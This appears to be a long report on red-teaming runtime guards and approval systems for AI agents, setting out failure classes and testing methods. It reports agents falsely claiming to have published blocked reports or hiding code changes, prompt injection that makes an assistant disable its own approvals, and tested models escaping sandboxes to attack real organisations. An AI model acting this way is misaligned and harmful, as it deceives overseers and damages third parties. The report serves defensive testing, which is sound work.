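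Binding doesn't help if the request misleads the approver. Kodathala and colleagues gave 15 language models 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests to judge. The models refused 30% of the attacks when they read the agent's own description, and 98% when they read a card that trusted software had generated from the actual call. In one case the agent had added a hidden recipient to an email, and all 15 models approved it when they read the agent's description but refused it when they read the card. With the cards, the models also refused 16% of the harmless requests, up from none. Most of those refusals were due to placeholder text in the test messages, and without them the rate would be about 2%. The study had no human participants, so it didn't measure how often people catch such attacks, which a later section covers.

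In *Approval Laundering*, Wang (2026) tested whether the actions of one product, Claude Code, stay within their approval when no attacker is involved. The agent worked on ordinary tasks in environments Wang had prepared. A run counted as a failure if a particular effect outside the approval occurred without a new request for approval.

| Situation | Runs that failed |
|---|---|
| An approved test command reads a file the approval doesn't name | 20 of 20 |
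| A permission from an earlier session applies in a later one | 20 of 20 |
| An approved command name leads to a different program | 20 of 20 |
| A helper agent uses the main agent's approval | 18 of 19 |
| An approved command triggers additional changes | 9 of 20 |
| The description of a command omits the file it affects | 2 of 20 |
| The agent uses an unapproved tool in place of an approved one | 0 of 19 |

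Wang measured these outcomes but decided what each approval covered without asking users. Someone who approves a test command may well expect it to read whatever files it needs, so some of the 20 failures in the first row may not be failures. Wang simulated the earlier session with a rule written in advance, and the result on descriptions is based only on whether a file's name appears. Every run also began with a summary of a previous session, so the runs weren't fully independent. The study is a working draft by one author about one version of one product, and its rates don't predict how often such failures occur in normal use.

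Wang's first scoring program counted a run as safe if Claude Code had denied any call in it, even if the denial came after the damage. Fixing this error raised the count in the first row from 16 to 20. Testers should therefore match each denial to a particular call.

Both studies propose a repair. Wang proposes a token that ties an approval to a person, an agent, a session, a tool, its arguments, a scope and an expiry time. Wang replayed 118 recorded runs with the token in place. Failures through helper agents fell from 18 to zero, and those across sessions fell from 20 to zero. Failures through additional changes fell only from nine to eight, and the approved test command still read the file in all 20 runs. The token compares a command with its approval, but in nearly all of these runs the agent issued exactly the approved command, and the failure came from what that command triggered. The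 token also blocked the action in all six live runs that tested helper agents and sessions, but no agent finished its task, and Wang didn't test whether the token admits legitimate reuse.

Kodathala and colleagues' design stores the approved call and executes that stored version once. In their scripted trials, it blocked every attempt to change or reuse a call after approval. The design addresses those failures thoroughly, but it doesn't control what the called program does next. Controlling side effects requires a sandbox or an inspection of a project's scripts before anyone approves a command that runs them. Wang suggests the inspection but has not tried it.

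A tester should save the request as the approver saw it, the full call as approved, and the full call as executed. The tester should also record the agent, the session, the number of executions and the resulting effects. If the two calls differ, this suggests that the approval wasn't bound to the exact call. If they match but the effects go beyond what was approved, binding won't solve the problem.

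### Guards that someone can weaken

A guard may be sound until someone changes its rules. ZwillGen, a law firm that sells red-team assessments of AI agents, reported testing a consumer assistant using only its ordinary chat window. According to the report, republished on Mondaq, the assistant's safety constraints were in plain text files that the agent had permission to edit. The testers removed the constraints, and the assistant became more willing to help plan attacks. Those constraints were instructions to the model, not a runtime guard, but a guard that reads its rules from a writable file has the same weakness.

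The account doesn't name the product, so outsiders can't check it, and ZwillGen profits when such findings worry potential clients. The version on the firm's own site, *When Red-Teaming Agentic AI, the System Can Help Red-Team Itself* (2026), leaves out the detailed case but lists guardrails that agents can overwrite as one of its recurring findings. It gives no count of products tested or affected.

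Public vulnerability reports are better evidence that the problem is real. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in GitHub Copilot that let hidden instructions in a project make the assistant change its own settings so that terminal commands no longer needed approval. It also lists related flaws in how several other products handle settings files. Even Wang's prototype had a gap of this kind, since the agent's account could read the file containing the key that protects the tokens.

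This failure comes from the false assumption that only the guard's owner can change the guard. The fix is to store the guard's rules, keys and logs where the agent's account can't access them, except perhaps to read the rules. Auto mode has a rule against an agent changing its own permission settings, but enforcement depends on a model's judgment, so a file permission is more reliable.

A downloaded project shouldn't be able to loosen the guard either. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a project's settings file can't switch a session to auto mode or to the mode that skips approvals. If the file requests auto mode, the session starts in the built-in default, even if the user has chosen a different mode. That default is now auto mode in interactive sessions, so a user who prefers manual approval should check which mode a downloaded project starts in.

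A tester can check for this failure by using the agent's account to attempt a harmless change to each of the guard's files. As evidence, the tester can record each file's owner and permissions, whether the change succeeded, and whether the guard's decisions changed afterwards.

Users also weaken guards, often for convenience. A shop employee tired of prompts might tell the guard to always allow refunds. In Kodathala and colleagues' simulations, giving a careless approver the option to permit similar actions in future raised one attack's success rate from 30% to 70%, because a single click then covered later requests. Anthropic's auto mode overrides the riskiest standing permissions, but the company concedes that its list of these will always be incomplete.

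*Aletheia* (2026) describes a way to test whether a coding agent needs the permissions that a project's rules request for it. The test is to remove a permission, repeat the task and check the resulting program. If the program still passes, the task didn't need the permission. Another task might need it, so testers should use the tasks the agent is deployed for and record the result with and without each permission. The fix for an excessive permission is to limit it to a particular action and target and let it expire. New tools and tasks will bring new permissions, so the review has to be repeated.

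Finally, some guards become more permissive when no user is present to approve actions. Li notes that by default Continue permits all shell commands in unattended runs, and OpenCode automatically allows actions it would otherwise ask about. Li reports permissive modes separately from bypasses of configured rules. Such a default is a bypass only if the stated claim covers unattended use, so the claim should be explicit about whether it does. These defaults treat an absent user as having agreed. It is safer to refuse any action that would need an answer. Auto mode returns each denial to the agent, and in an unattended run it ends the process after three consecutive denials or 20 in total.

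A guard may also fail to run in this mode. Wang tried to repeat the approval study on Codex 0.154.0 in its mode for scripts. Codex recognized the checking program that Wang had installed but didn't start it for either a shell command or a file write. Wang couldn't determine whether the release or the configuration was the cause. Testers should therefore repeat their tests with nobody present and record the mode, the settings in force and proof that the guard ran.

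### The classes of failure together

A repair that makes the underlying assumption true or unnecessary removes a class of failure, while one that only blocks the tester's example removes a single instance. The table covers the failures described so far, including those in which the guard never checks the action a program carries out.

| Class | What fails | Test that reveals it | What a fix removes |
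|---|---|---|---|
| Unwatched route | The effect occurs without a check | Try every known route and compare the effects with the guard's log | The class, if all routes share one check; one instance, if the maker adds a check to a single route |
| Incomplete list | An equivalent action matches no entry | Produce each forbidden effect in another way | One instance, if the maker adds an entry; most of the class, if the guard permits only narrowly described actions |
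| Different readings | The guard and the program interpret a request differently | Compare the logged action with the program's own records | The class, if the program carries out the guard's interpretation; one instance, if the maker corrects a parser |
| Outdated check | The target changes after the check | Compare the target at approval with the target at execution | The class, if every action checks its target again at the moment of use |
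| Misread permission | The guard takes a goal for consent | Pair permitted and unpermitted actions with the same goal | Some instances, if the maker rewords the model's instructions; the class for any effect that a fixed rule forbids |
| Harmful sequence | Acceptable steps add up to a forbidden outcome | Compare the final state with the claim | The class for totals, if the count covers every session; otherwise only known patterns |
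| Unbound approval | The action changes or repeats after approval | Compare the approved and executed calls, and count executions | The class, if the system stores the approved call and executes it once |
| Side effects | An approved command does more than the approval covers | Record all changes, including those by programs it starts | One instance, if the maker removes a script; the class for effects that a sandbox blocks |
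| Misleading request | The approver reads an inaccurate description | Compare the request on screen with the full call | The class, if trusted software writes the request from the call; the approver can still err |
| Writable guard | The agent or a project changes the rules | Attempt a harmless change from the agent's account | The class, if the agent can't write to anything that controls the guard; one instance, if the maker protects a single file |
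| Broad standing permission | An old permission covers a new, risky action | Remove the permission and repeat the task | One instance, since users will grant others |
| Permissive unattended mode | The guard allows what it would normally escalate, or doesn't run | Repeat the tests with nobody present | The class, if the guard always runs and refuses whatever needs an answer |

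## Running an in-house test and knowing its limits

If a guard's maker starts by trying a few attacks, it will probably find some bypasses but won't know how many it missed. Much of the work in a good in-house test goes into finding that out. Suppose the company that makes the furniture shop's guard assigns two employees to test it before the next release.

### From the claim to the retest

The testers start with the stated claim about the guard. If it is vague, they rewrite it before testing, because a claim written after the results tends to fit them. They also record the guard's version and settings, the agent's tools, and the exact models behind the agent and the guard, since a provider can update a judging model while the guard's code stays the same. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) tested guards and sandboxes around a coding agent. Their records of an early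 round of 300 runs didn't show which version of their code had been running, so they kept those results separate and drew no conclusions about causes from them.

Next, they list every route to each forbidden effect and try each one, as in the coverage test described earlier. The shop's list should include the refund tool, the spreadsheet, any scripts the agent writes and any helper agents it starts. However long the test runs, the testers won't attack a route they haven't listed.

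Before attacking the real guard, the testers check the test itself. A colleague makes ten copies of the guard and breaks each one in a different way. In one copy the limit is €1,000 instead of €100, and in another the running total for an order resets at midnight. The testers run their cases against the copies without knowing what is wrong with them. If they find only six of the ten planted defects, they would probably miss plenty of real ones too. Suppose the same cases then turn up nine real defects in the guard. If real and planted defects are equally easy to find, the total is roughly:

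estimated real defects = real defects found × (defects planted / planted defects found) = 9 × 10/6 = 15

About six would then remain. This estimate is probably optimistic, because people plant the kinds of defect they can think of and test for the same kinds.

Attacks need a similar check, so the testers first run each one with the guard switched off. In one of Singh and Srinivasa's comparisons, the agent never attempted the forbidden file change, even with no restrictions in place, so they gave none of the controls credit for preventing it.

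The testers also divide their cases into a tuning set, which the developers may study, and a held-out set. Keeping all variants of a scenario in the same set is better than splitting the cases at random. A random split might put a case with three €80 refunds in the tuning set and one with four €60 refunds in the held-out set. A guard that handles the first will handle the second, so passing the second is little evidence that it can handle unfamiliar attacks. A held-out case stops being held out once a developer learns that the guard failed it and writes a fix.

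The attacks should be adaptive, so the testers need time to study each refusal before they try again. A model can do some of this work. *Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, describes a benchmark in which a language model plays the attacker, reads the defender's earlier responses and changes its approach each round. The defender treats each round as a new conversation, much as a guard does if it keeps no record of failed attempts. The testers should record how many hours they spent and how many attempts they made, because finding no bypass in 20,000 attempts is stronger evidence than finding none in 20.

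Testers score an attempt by checking the payment provider's statement and the changed files, and they ignore what the agent says it did. In one of Singh and Srinivasa's experiments, a filter blocked all four reports an agent tried to publish, but each time the agent claimed it had published the report. The receiving server had no record of any of them. Checking whether the agent finished its task doesn't reveal harm either. In Singh and Srinivasa's 110-run pilot, 11 of the 70 attack runs did harm, and the agent passed the check for the user's task in all 11.

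Suppose the shop's testers have 23 successful attempts. Fourteen split a refund into pieces and nine go through the spreadsheet, so the developers have two root causes to fix. Afterwards the testers rerun the 23 old cases, but this shows only whether the fixes handle those cases. They learn more from new cases, preferably written by someone who knows how the fixes work and wants to get around them. They also rerun a set of permitted actions to check for false blocks, because a guard that now blocks any second refund on an order stops split refunds but also blocks legitimate ones.

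### One maker's test of its own gates

In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) reports a test that followed most of this procedure. Philipp works at secunet, a German security company. The project uses AI agents to write programs that check mathematical proofs. People review the specifications but not the code, so a series of gates has to stop agents from cutting corners. One gate is a runtime guard, which refuses tool calls that would change a specification after review. Other gates check finished work for problems such as tests that can never fail. The proof checkers are a further safeguard, because they come with a mathematical proof that they accept only valid results.

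Philipp first wanted AI agents to attack the gates freely, but their safety training made them refuse or stop. He then ran a fixed catalogue of planted defects, one for each variant of an attack, through the gates the project uses. The tests ran in an isolated area. He judged whether an attack had worked using evidence from outside the gate under attack, such as an independent program that confirmed a supposed proof was false.

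Of 61 planted defects, 14 got through. None of the 44 aimed at the proof checkers or at a related program that validates translations got through. The other gates, which enforce the project's rules, let through 14 of 17. Seven of those 17 were tests that could never fail, such as one that compared a file with itself, and all seven got through because no gate looked for such tests.

The guard on specifications had a familiar flaw. It was designed as if agents would change files only with their file-editing tools, so it didn't stop changes made through the shell. The repaired guard also checks shell commands and blocks common ones that write to a protected file, though Philipp concedes that it doesn't recognize every such command. By the standard of the earlier sections, this repair fixes some instances of the flaw but not the whole class. A more complete repair, which Philipp leaves for later,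 would deny the agents' account permission to write to those files.

After the repairs, none of the 61 planted defects got through. Philipp points out that the repairs were written for this catalogue, so this result doesn't show that they would stop the next variant. One repair had already failed in this way. To stop agents from altering the code that prints a verdict, the project froze the text of the relevant functions. A reviewer from outside the project then devised two more variants, and both got through (they are among the 14). If Philipp had retested only the original attack, he would have recorded the repair as a success. The project now freezes the whole file.

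The planted defects came from the AI agent that coordinated the project, and AI agents had also written the gates. Philipp acknowledges that such a catalogue can't include attacks nobody thought of. Tests based on the catalogue missed at least one important gap. The program that validates translations had withstood every attack, but nothing required anyone to run it. The coordinating agent noticed this by searching for every place where the project used the program.

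Planting defects also exposed weak tests. Philipp reports that the agents' original tests for one parser missed 15 of 18 deliberate errors, three of which would have let the system accept false results. The agents then added 101 tests, which caught all 18. This parser had no second version to compare it with, so passing the original tests would have been misleading.

The test also had measurement problems. Early on, the checker appeared to have accepted two proofs it had rejected, because the test read the wrong program's exit code. Before the free-form attacks stopped, one attacking agent had also changed the code that prints verdicts, but its final report stated that it had created nothing. Singh and Srinivasa's agent, by contrast, claimed effects that never happened.

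### What insiders do best

Philipp's test depended on access that few outsiders would get. He could run defects through the real gates, search the code for a missing requirement and repair the gates between rounds. Li could do the same with the three versions of ShellPlan. An outside team on a two-week contract may leave before the first repair is ready.

Insiders also have real traffic. An outsider can invent forbidden refunds but has to guess what a normal week at the shop looks like, and the false-block rate depends on that. In the larger of the two test sets that *AgentTrust* describes, about 55% of the 630 actions are dangerous, deliberately more than in normal use, so overall accuracy on the set doesn't predict accuracy at work. The maker of the shop's guard could replay last month's refunds, with customers' names removed, and count how many the new version would stop.

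Incident logs are probably the best source of new test cases. They include refunds that a manager reversed and tool calls that the guard allowed but a person later questioned. Outsiders seldom see these. Anthropic's 52 real dangerous actions, which a later section covers, came from such records. But logs are biased because they contain only the failures that somebody noticed.

It matters little who finds a bypass if others can reproduce it. When the maker shows that three refunds of €80 leave the account without approval, the shop can repeat the test with a dummy order and need not trust the maker. A clean result is harder to check. Its strength depends on which routes were on the list, what share of planted defects the testers found, and how much time and skill they put into the attacks. Most of the limits of in-house testing therefore concern clean results and low miss rates.

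### When the maker writes the exam

AgentTrust uses the term "self-refereeing" for a common problem in safety evaluation. When the same people develop a guard and write its test cases, the cases tend to reflect what the guard is good at. This can happen even if the developers aren't trying to cheat, because someone who thinks of a dangerous command while writing rules will think of it again while writing tests.

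AgentTrust's guard has 170 rules, and its developer took three precautions. First, four rules match invented web addresses in the test cases, such as those of imaginary attackers, so the developer put them in a separate file that the guard doesn't load in normal use. Second, after freezing a version of the rules, the developer wrote another set of 630 actions, covering programming languages and tools that the original 300 leave out. Third, the developer made all the cases, labels and test programs public, and invites others to write cases and dispute the labels.

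The results for the version without the four special rules and without a judging model are close on the two sets:

| Test set | Correct decisions | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 actions used in development | 95.0% | 5.4% | 2.3% |
| 630 further actions | 95.4% | 6.4% | 2.1% |

In these figures, a warning on a forbidden action counts as a miss because the action still goes ahead. A warning on a permitted action counts as a false block. The paper's headline score for the second set is 96.7%, but its comparison with other guards and its tests of individual components both give 95.4%.

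The first precaution clearly helps. Loading the four special rules would have raised the guard's score on the first set by two percentage points, to 97.0%, but customers would not have seen that gain. The second precaution is weaker than it looks, because whenever one of the 630 actions revealed a missing rule, the developer added the rule and kept the action in the set. Neither score therefore shows how the guard does on actions its developer has not seen. The paper discloses this practice and doesn't claim that the guard was new to these cases. For example, if a guard misses 10 of 100 new attacks and its developer writes a narrow rule for eight of them, the miss rate on a repeat test falls to 2%, while on another 100 attacks it may still be close to 10%.

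Publishing the cases takes little effort and lets anyone check them, but it helps only if somebody does. The labels would benefit from such a check because the developer alone decided which of the 300 actions were dangerous, following the developer's own written procedure. The project recommends that outsiders label some of the cases to see whether they agree, but the paper reports no such comparison.

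The developer also found a blind spot in the two sets by switching off parts of the guard, which works like planting a defect. Switching off the part that is supposed to recognize harmful sequences of actions changed neither score, because every test case consists of a single action. Without another part, which uncovers disguised commands, the score on the original 300 actions stayed the same but the miss rate on the 630 rose from 6.4% to 15.7%, so anyone using only the first set could have broken this part without noticing.

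The developer could fix most of these problems without an outsider. They could have recorded the score on the 630 actions before adding any rules, then written a third set to test the additions. A colleague could have labelled the cases independently. The paper already lists a set of multi-step attacks as future work. But an insider can't easily forget how the guard works while writing cases for it, and a developer working alone has no colleague to label them.

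### Defects that a test generator cannot produce

One answer to self-refereeing is to let a program write the cases. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) took this approach further than most. It describes software in which an agent works on a task until a separate program, called a gate, confirms that the work is done. Gates check finished work rather than tool calls, but like guards, they fail when they accept something they should reject.

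To test the gates, Bhardwaj and colleagues damaged finished pieces of work and checked whether the gates still accepted them. A program made some of the changes mechanically, and an automatic check of its code ensured that it could not consult a gate when choosing what to damage. For defects that mechanical changes can't express, they used five AI models that had been told only what the work was for. Whether a piece counted as damaged depended only on the change made to it, so nobody could drop a case because a gate had accepted it.

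This method found 47 gates that would accept anything of a certain kind, all in code that had already shipped and passed review. The most instructive example is a gate meant to catch invented legal citations. It built its search pattern from its own list of genuine sources, so it never examined an invented citation to a source that wasn't on the list. When the search found nothing wrong, the gate treated every citation as checked.

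After Bhardwaj and colleagues repaired the gates, the gates accepted none of 209 damaged pieces, but the repairs had been based on that same collection of damage. When the researchers tested a new family of changes without altering the gates further, the gates wrongly accepted 23.3%. The same people tested the same gates both times, so the difference came from the cases. A maker that reports a miss rate of zero on cases it has used for repairs should expect a higher rate on new ones, though the size of the gap will vary.

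Neither kind of generator could reach another class of defect, which Bhardwaj and colleagues call self-attestation. A gate has this defect if it applies a strict standard to a value supplied by the thing it is judging. Suppose the shop's guard allows no refund larger than the original payment, but takes the amount of that payment from the agent's request. The rule is sound, but the agent can get a refund of any size approved by overstating the payment. The mistake is to assume that a strict rule makes the value it checks reliable, and the repair is to look up the amount in a record the agent can't change.

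The generators could not have produced this defect however long they ran, because they altered only the agents' work and the defect was in the software that reads it. AI agents that hadn't written the code found three cases during a later audit, in parts of the software that share no code. The test was therefore limited partly by its method and partly by who was looking. The agents that found the cases did not come from an independent organization, and other makers could arrange a similar review. But those makers would first have to suspect that their generator has such a gap, and they would have no reason to if their own test showed zero misses.

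### Errors in the scoring

A good set of attacks can still yield wrong numbers if the scoring is faulty. Singh and Srinivasa are unusually open about this. They tested a small guard they had written, both alone and with a sandbox, and later added existing products. To detect leaks, they placed a secret marker in a file and searched everything the agent sent for that marker.

In one study of 72 runs, Singh and Srinivasa's detector recognized the encoded marker in five messages. When they decoded the messages separately, they found it in three more. Two of the missed leaks had occurred with the guard alone, so the number of harmful runs there rose from two of six to four of six. The detector had checked for the secret in only certain forms. Decoding each message before searching it fixes this for known encodings, but Singh and Srinivasa caution that other leaks might remain.

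Other errors affected the checks of whether the agent had done its legitimate task. Six checks depended on files on the host computer that nobody had saved, so no one could verify 60 results afterwards. The researchers rewrote the checks and ran a new round of 300 tests. Another check tested only whether a status file contained any text, which it already did before the agent started, so the agent could have passed by doing nothing.

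The software that ran the tests also had faults. Eight runs failed because it built an invalid web address whenever the agent left out a slash. The uploads were harmless, so the failures could have been mistaken for false blocks. Singh and Srinivasa excluded the eight runs, fixed the fault and ran them again.

In 12 of 80 runs with a commercial-style combination of guard and sandbox, the guard's judging model ran out of space before giving a verdict, and the guard blocked the call by default. Singh and Srinivasa left these runs unscored, because counting them as successes would credit the model with decisions it never made. They reported the range of possible results instead. For the guard without the restrictive sandbox, four of the eight scored attack runs did harm and another four runs had no score, so the harm rate over all 12 planned runs could be anywhere from 33% (4/12) to 67% (8/12).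 In a later replay with more space, the judging model blocked all 12 unscored calls. That suggests the space limit caused the missing verdicts, but the replay cannot replace the missing outcomes.

Makers can't rely on a test just because somebody else wrote it. Singh and Srinivasa also ran tasks from AgentDojo, a public benchmark of simulated office work. One of its checks was meant to detect whether the agent had sent private information in the description of a bank transfer. Because of a coding error, it counted any transfer to the attacker, whatever the description said. The check counted four of the six runs with planted instructions as successful attacks. The agent did send the attacker money in all four, but nothing showed that it had sent the intended information.

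Almost none of these errors arose because the tester had made the guard. Some made the controls look better and others made them look worse. Singh and Srinivasa could correct several because they had kept the messages, the files and the agent's actions, rather than only pass or fail results. A tester can catch others in advance by running the scoring program on a few outcomes whose correct scores are known, including one in which the agent does nothing and one with a leak in an unusual form. Being the maker may affect how soon an error is noticed, since a fault that makes the guard look bad gets attention at once, while one that makes it look good may go unnoticed for months.

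### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

In a static test, the attacks are fixed before the test begins. Such tests are easy to repeat and good for comparing two versions of a guard. But they can give a false impression of security, because a real attacker chooses the attack after seeing the defence.

In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues published *The Attacker Moves Second*, which retested twelve published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to make a model give help it should refuse). Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero, but they typically used a fixed list of attacks or weak automated attacks not designed for the particular defence. Nasr and colleagues adapted several general search methods, including one guided by people, to each defence and put far more effort into the search. Their attacks succeeded more than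 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

The success rate against a guard in use may be lower than nine in ten. The attackers spent considerable resources, and defences against jailbreaks protect a model's answers, not its tool calls. A sandbox or a fixed rule on payments may hold up better than a defence that depends on how a model reads a text. The result is still a strong reason to distrust static scores, because a defence with a score near zero was easy to defeat for someone who prepared for it.

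Part of the gap can arise even if the attacker learns nothing. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An attacker who learns from each refusal should do better. A maker should therefore report both how often a single attempt succeeds and how often a persistent attacker eventually reaches the goal. A later section covers how many attempts are needed to support such figures and how uncertain they remain.

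We can't tell from Nasr and colleagues' study whether the gap exists because makers test their own work, since the retests changed both the testers and the method. A better comparison would have makers run the strong attacks, or outsiders run the weak ones. The researchers' search methods are general, so a maker could use them. It also has the advantage of knowing the design and being able to retest at will. This suggests that much of the problem is weak testing methods. But a maker whose tests show a near-zero attack success rate, and which has a release date to meet, has little reason to spend another month trying to break its own guard.

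A company can guard against this temptation by fixing the effort in advance. It might decide that three people will attack for four weeks, and that the test will end only after the full four weeks, even if the results look good sooner. It can also reward testers for the root causes they find, and choose testers who didn't build the guard. These measures also help with a shared blind spot. A colleague from the payments team might notice within minutes that the spreadsheet is missing from the list of routes.

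An in-house test has other limits, however carefully the staff work. The maker still decides which effects the claim covers, how many weeks to allow for the test and whether an unwelcome result delays the release. If it runs five tests and publishes only the best result, the published test may itself be flawless, but the shop cannot find out about the other four.

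## Ordering a test from an outside team

An outside team tests what the contract specifies, so the buyer's choices before the test matter about as much as the team's skill. Here the buyer is the guard's maker, but a customer such as the shop would face the same choices. The next section covers who should pay.

### Access to the code

In a black-box test, the team uses the product as any customer would, without seeing its code or internal settings. This shows how far an ordinary attacker can get, and the maker doesn't have to share anything confidential. A team with the source code spends less of its paid time guessing which routes exist and what the product's lists contain.

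AI coding assistants also make a defence's code more useful to attackers. In *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, a paper from a 2025 workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, assistants such as Claude Code read the code of three defences against prompt injection: DataSentinel, Melon and DRIFT. The assistants worked out the defences' hidden prompts and assumptions, then wrote attacks tailored to them. These raised attack success rates "by up to 50–60%".

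The abstract doesn't specify whether these are percentage points. If 20% of ordinary attacks succeed, a rise of 60 percentage points takes the rate to 80%, while a relative rise of 60% takes it only to 32%. The figure is also a maximum, and it combines the gains from seeing the code with the gains from patiently adapting the attack. It still suggests that a black-box test of an open-source guard underestimates attackers, since they can give the code to an assistant themselves.

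A buyer can get both kinds of result if the team starts without the code and receives it after a few days. The team has to work in this order because it can't forget the code once it has read it. The report then lists each phase's findings separately. Whenever the team finds a flaw in the code, it should also reproduce the flaw on a normal installation, since the flawed part may be switched off there or out of an attacker's reach.

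### Fixed scenarios, open-ended search and the budget

With a fixed set of scenarios, a buyer can calculate miss rates, compare two guards and repeat the test on the next version. But the set contains only what its writers thought of. In an open-ended search, the testers follow up whatever looks promising, so they are more likely to find a new root cause. Their results don't give a meaningful miss rate, because the testers concentrate on the guard's weak points.

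Even an open-ended search is limited by the team's tools and access. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares AI red-teaming with testing a bank's security. Lockpicks help a team test the building, but they would look suspicious if the team were trying to talk its way past the staff. Similarly, a program that can only write emails to the office agent will never test the nightly payout. The contract should therefore specify which parts of the system the attacker controls and which tools the team will bring.

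The budget can be set in hours for human testers, who may study a refusal for a day before making a single attempt, or in attempts for programs, which can make thousands overnight, though many of these may be variants of one idea. Too small a budget of either kind can give misleading results. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used a language model that revised its attacks over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets from other models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 revealed all their secrets within ten rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took longer but eventually revealed all three of its secrets, so a test that stopped after ten rounds would have made it look safer than it was.

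Across more than 20,000 attacks on nine arrangements of defences, every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that held was a filter in ordinary program code, which checked each answer before the user received it and leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. These defences were meant to keep secrets out of a model's answers, not to guard payments, but the result suggests aiming most attempts at the parts of a guard that depend on a model's judgment. Testing a fixed rule takes fewer attempts but more hours looking for routes around it.

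A sensible order sets a number of hours for the search for bypasses and a number of cases for the fixed set. It excludes days lost to late passwords or broken installations from testing time. It also requires the team to use all its hours, even if it finds a bypass on the first morning.

### Testing the guard alone or the whole product

A team can test the guard alone by feeding it recorded tool calls along with the conversations that led to them. This is fast, and any wrong decision is clearly the guard's. In the earlier example of 200 attempts against the whole office agent, only 50 produced a refund request that reached the guard, so testing the guard directly avoids paying for the other 150.

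But that test can't reveal a route that the guard doesn't watch, or a sandbox that switches off once the guard approves a command. The product can also have flaws unrelated to AI. The consultancy Milliman, which had the firm DeepKeep attack an agent Milliman had built, reports that an autonomous agent broke into McKinsey's internal AI platform in February 2026. According to Milliman, the agent got in through an old type of database flaw in less than two hours and exposed 46.5 million chat messages. OWASP's *AI security testing* treats conventional security testing as a separate strategy from attacks on the model, so a buyer who orders only "AI red-teaming" may get only the attacks on the model.

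For most guards, it makes sense to order both, with the rates coming from the guard alone and the search covering the whole product.

### The held-out set, severity and the retest

The outside team should keep the held-out set, because otherwise the maker's customers have to trust that nobody tuned the guard on it. The set can still leak if the guard runs on the maker's servers, since every case is recorded in the maker's logs, where a developer can read the failures. The team should run the guard on a separate installation, or the maker should agree to seal those logs until the test is over.

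The team needs a second set of test cases for the retest, because the developers will have based their repairs on the first. The contract should forbid the team from selling the same cases to other clients as new work.

People will disagree about severity. Suppose the testers get €105 refunded on one order without approval, when the limit is €100. The maker calls this trivial, while the testers point out that an attacker could do it on every order. They can avoid most such arguments by writing a severity scale before the test, based on what an attacker can make happen, how often, and with what access. The testers then apply the scale, and the maker can add a comment to the report but can't change a rating.

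The original contract should include a retest. The people who found a flaw know best how someone might get around its repair, and they may be working for another client by the time the maker asks for a new quote. The retest should include new variants of each attack and check whether the guard now blocks legitimate actions. Its price should not depend on how many repairs work.

### Choosing the team

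OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, issued *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0* in February 2026 to help buyers tell real attacks from superficial ones. The document treats agents that call tools separately from simple chatbots because the agents need more demanding tests.

According to Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder*, the guide describes a strong provider as one that:

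- carries out attacks over several turns that others can reproduce
- designs tests for the client's system and finds things that are new
- tests systems that keep information between sessions
- has a person verify every serious finding
- explains what each technical failure would mean for the business

A weak provider passes off a stock collection of jailbreaks as its own work, promises one-click testing or complete coverage, or checks only what the model writes. The last flaw matters most when testing a guard, because an agent's replies don't prove what it did.

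The guide also recommends measures that a buyer can check, such as the rate of unsafe tool calls, and warns against scores with no explanation of how the provider calculated severity. A buyer should ask for the denominator of any such rate.

Another of its criteria is that logs allow an exact replay of a multi-step attack. Running the agent again may not reproduce the attack, because a language model can respond differently to the same text. But if the log contains every tool call, someone can send the recorded calls to the guard in the same order. If a model judges the calls, its decisions may vary too, so the replay should be run several times.

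usd's review of the guide (2026) criticizes it for giving automated tools too much prominence and for neglecting the web pages, databases and permissions around an AI system. usd is a German firm that sells tests by human experts, so it benefits from this argument. The second criticism seems fair for a guard, given how many of the failures in earlier sections came from the surrounding software.

Providers can easily claim all of these strengths, but a buyer can check some of them by asking for an old report with the client's name removed, then asking the provider to replay one finding. The buyer can also give the team a separate copy of the guard containing the planted defects from the in-house test, tell it that some defects are deliberate, and count how many of those it finds in a day. A team that finds one of five is unlikely to find most of the real defects.

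### When the test reaches real systems

A test can also harm people who have nothing to do with it. In 2026, several AI models broke into real organisations while their developers or outside partners were testing them.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests that Anthropic ran in environments built by Irregular, an outside evaluation firm. In each exercise, a Claude model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompt described the model's environment as a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies and says neither knew about the connection.

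One of the fictional companies shared its name with a real website. In four runs, a model attacked the real company and got into a database containing several hundred rows of production data. In a second exercise, a model published a malicious software package on a public registry, and the package ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. In a third, a model that couldn't reach its fictional target scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application.

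The companies wrongly assumed that the environment was sealed and that an invented name would lead only to an invented target. Nobody had checked every possible connection. The prompt described the environment but didn't limit where the model could look, as if a model that believed it was offline couldn't do any damage outside. Nobody was watching the runs closely enough to stop them.

Anthropic found the cases only because OpenAI had disclosed a different one. OpenAI's models had used an unknown vulnerability to escape an isolated test and reach the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 stored runs in which Claude might have had internet access. It began the search on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, and had found the three incidents by 24 July. They involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic at first managed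 to reach two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

Spot checks would probably have missed these runs. A random sample of 1,000 of the 141,006 would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that, before the incidents, it generally reviewed only a sample of such transcripts after the fact.

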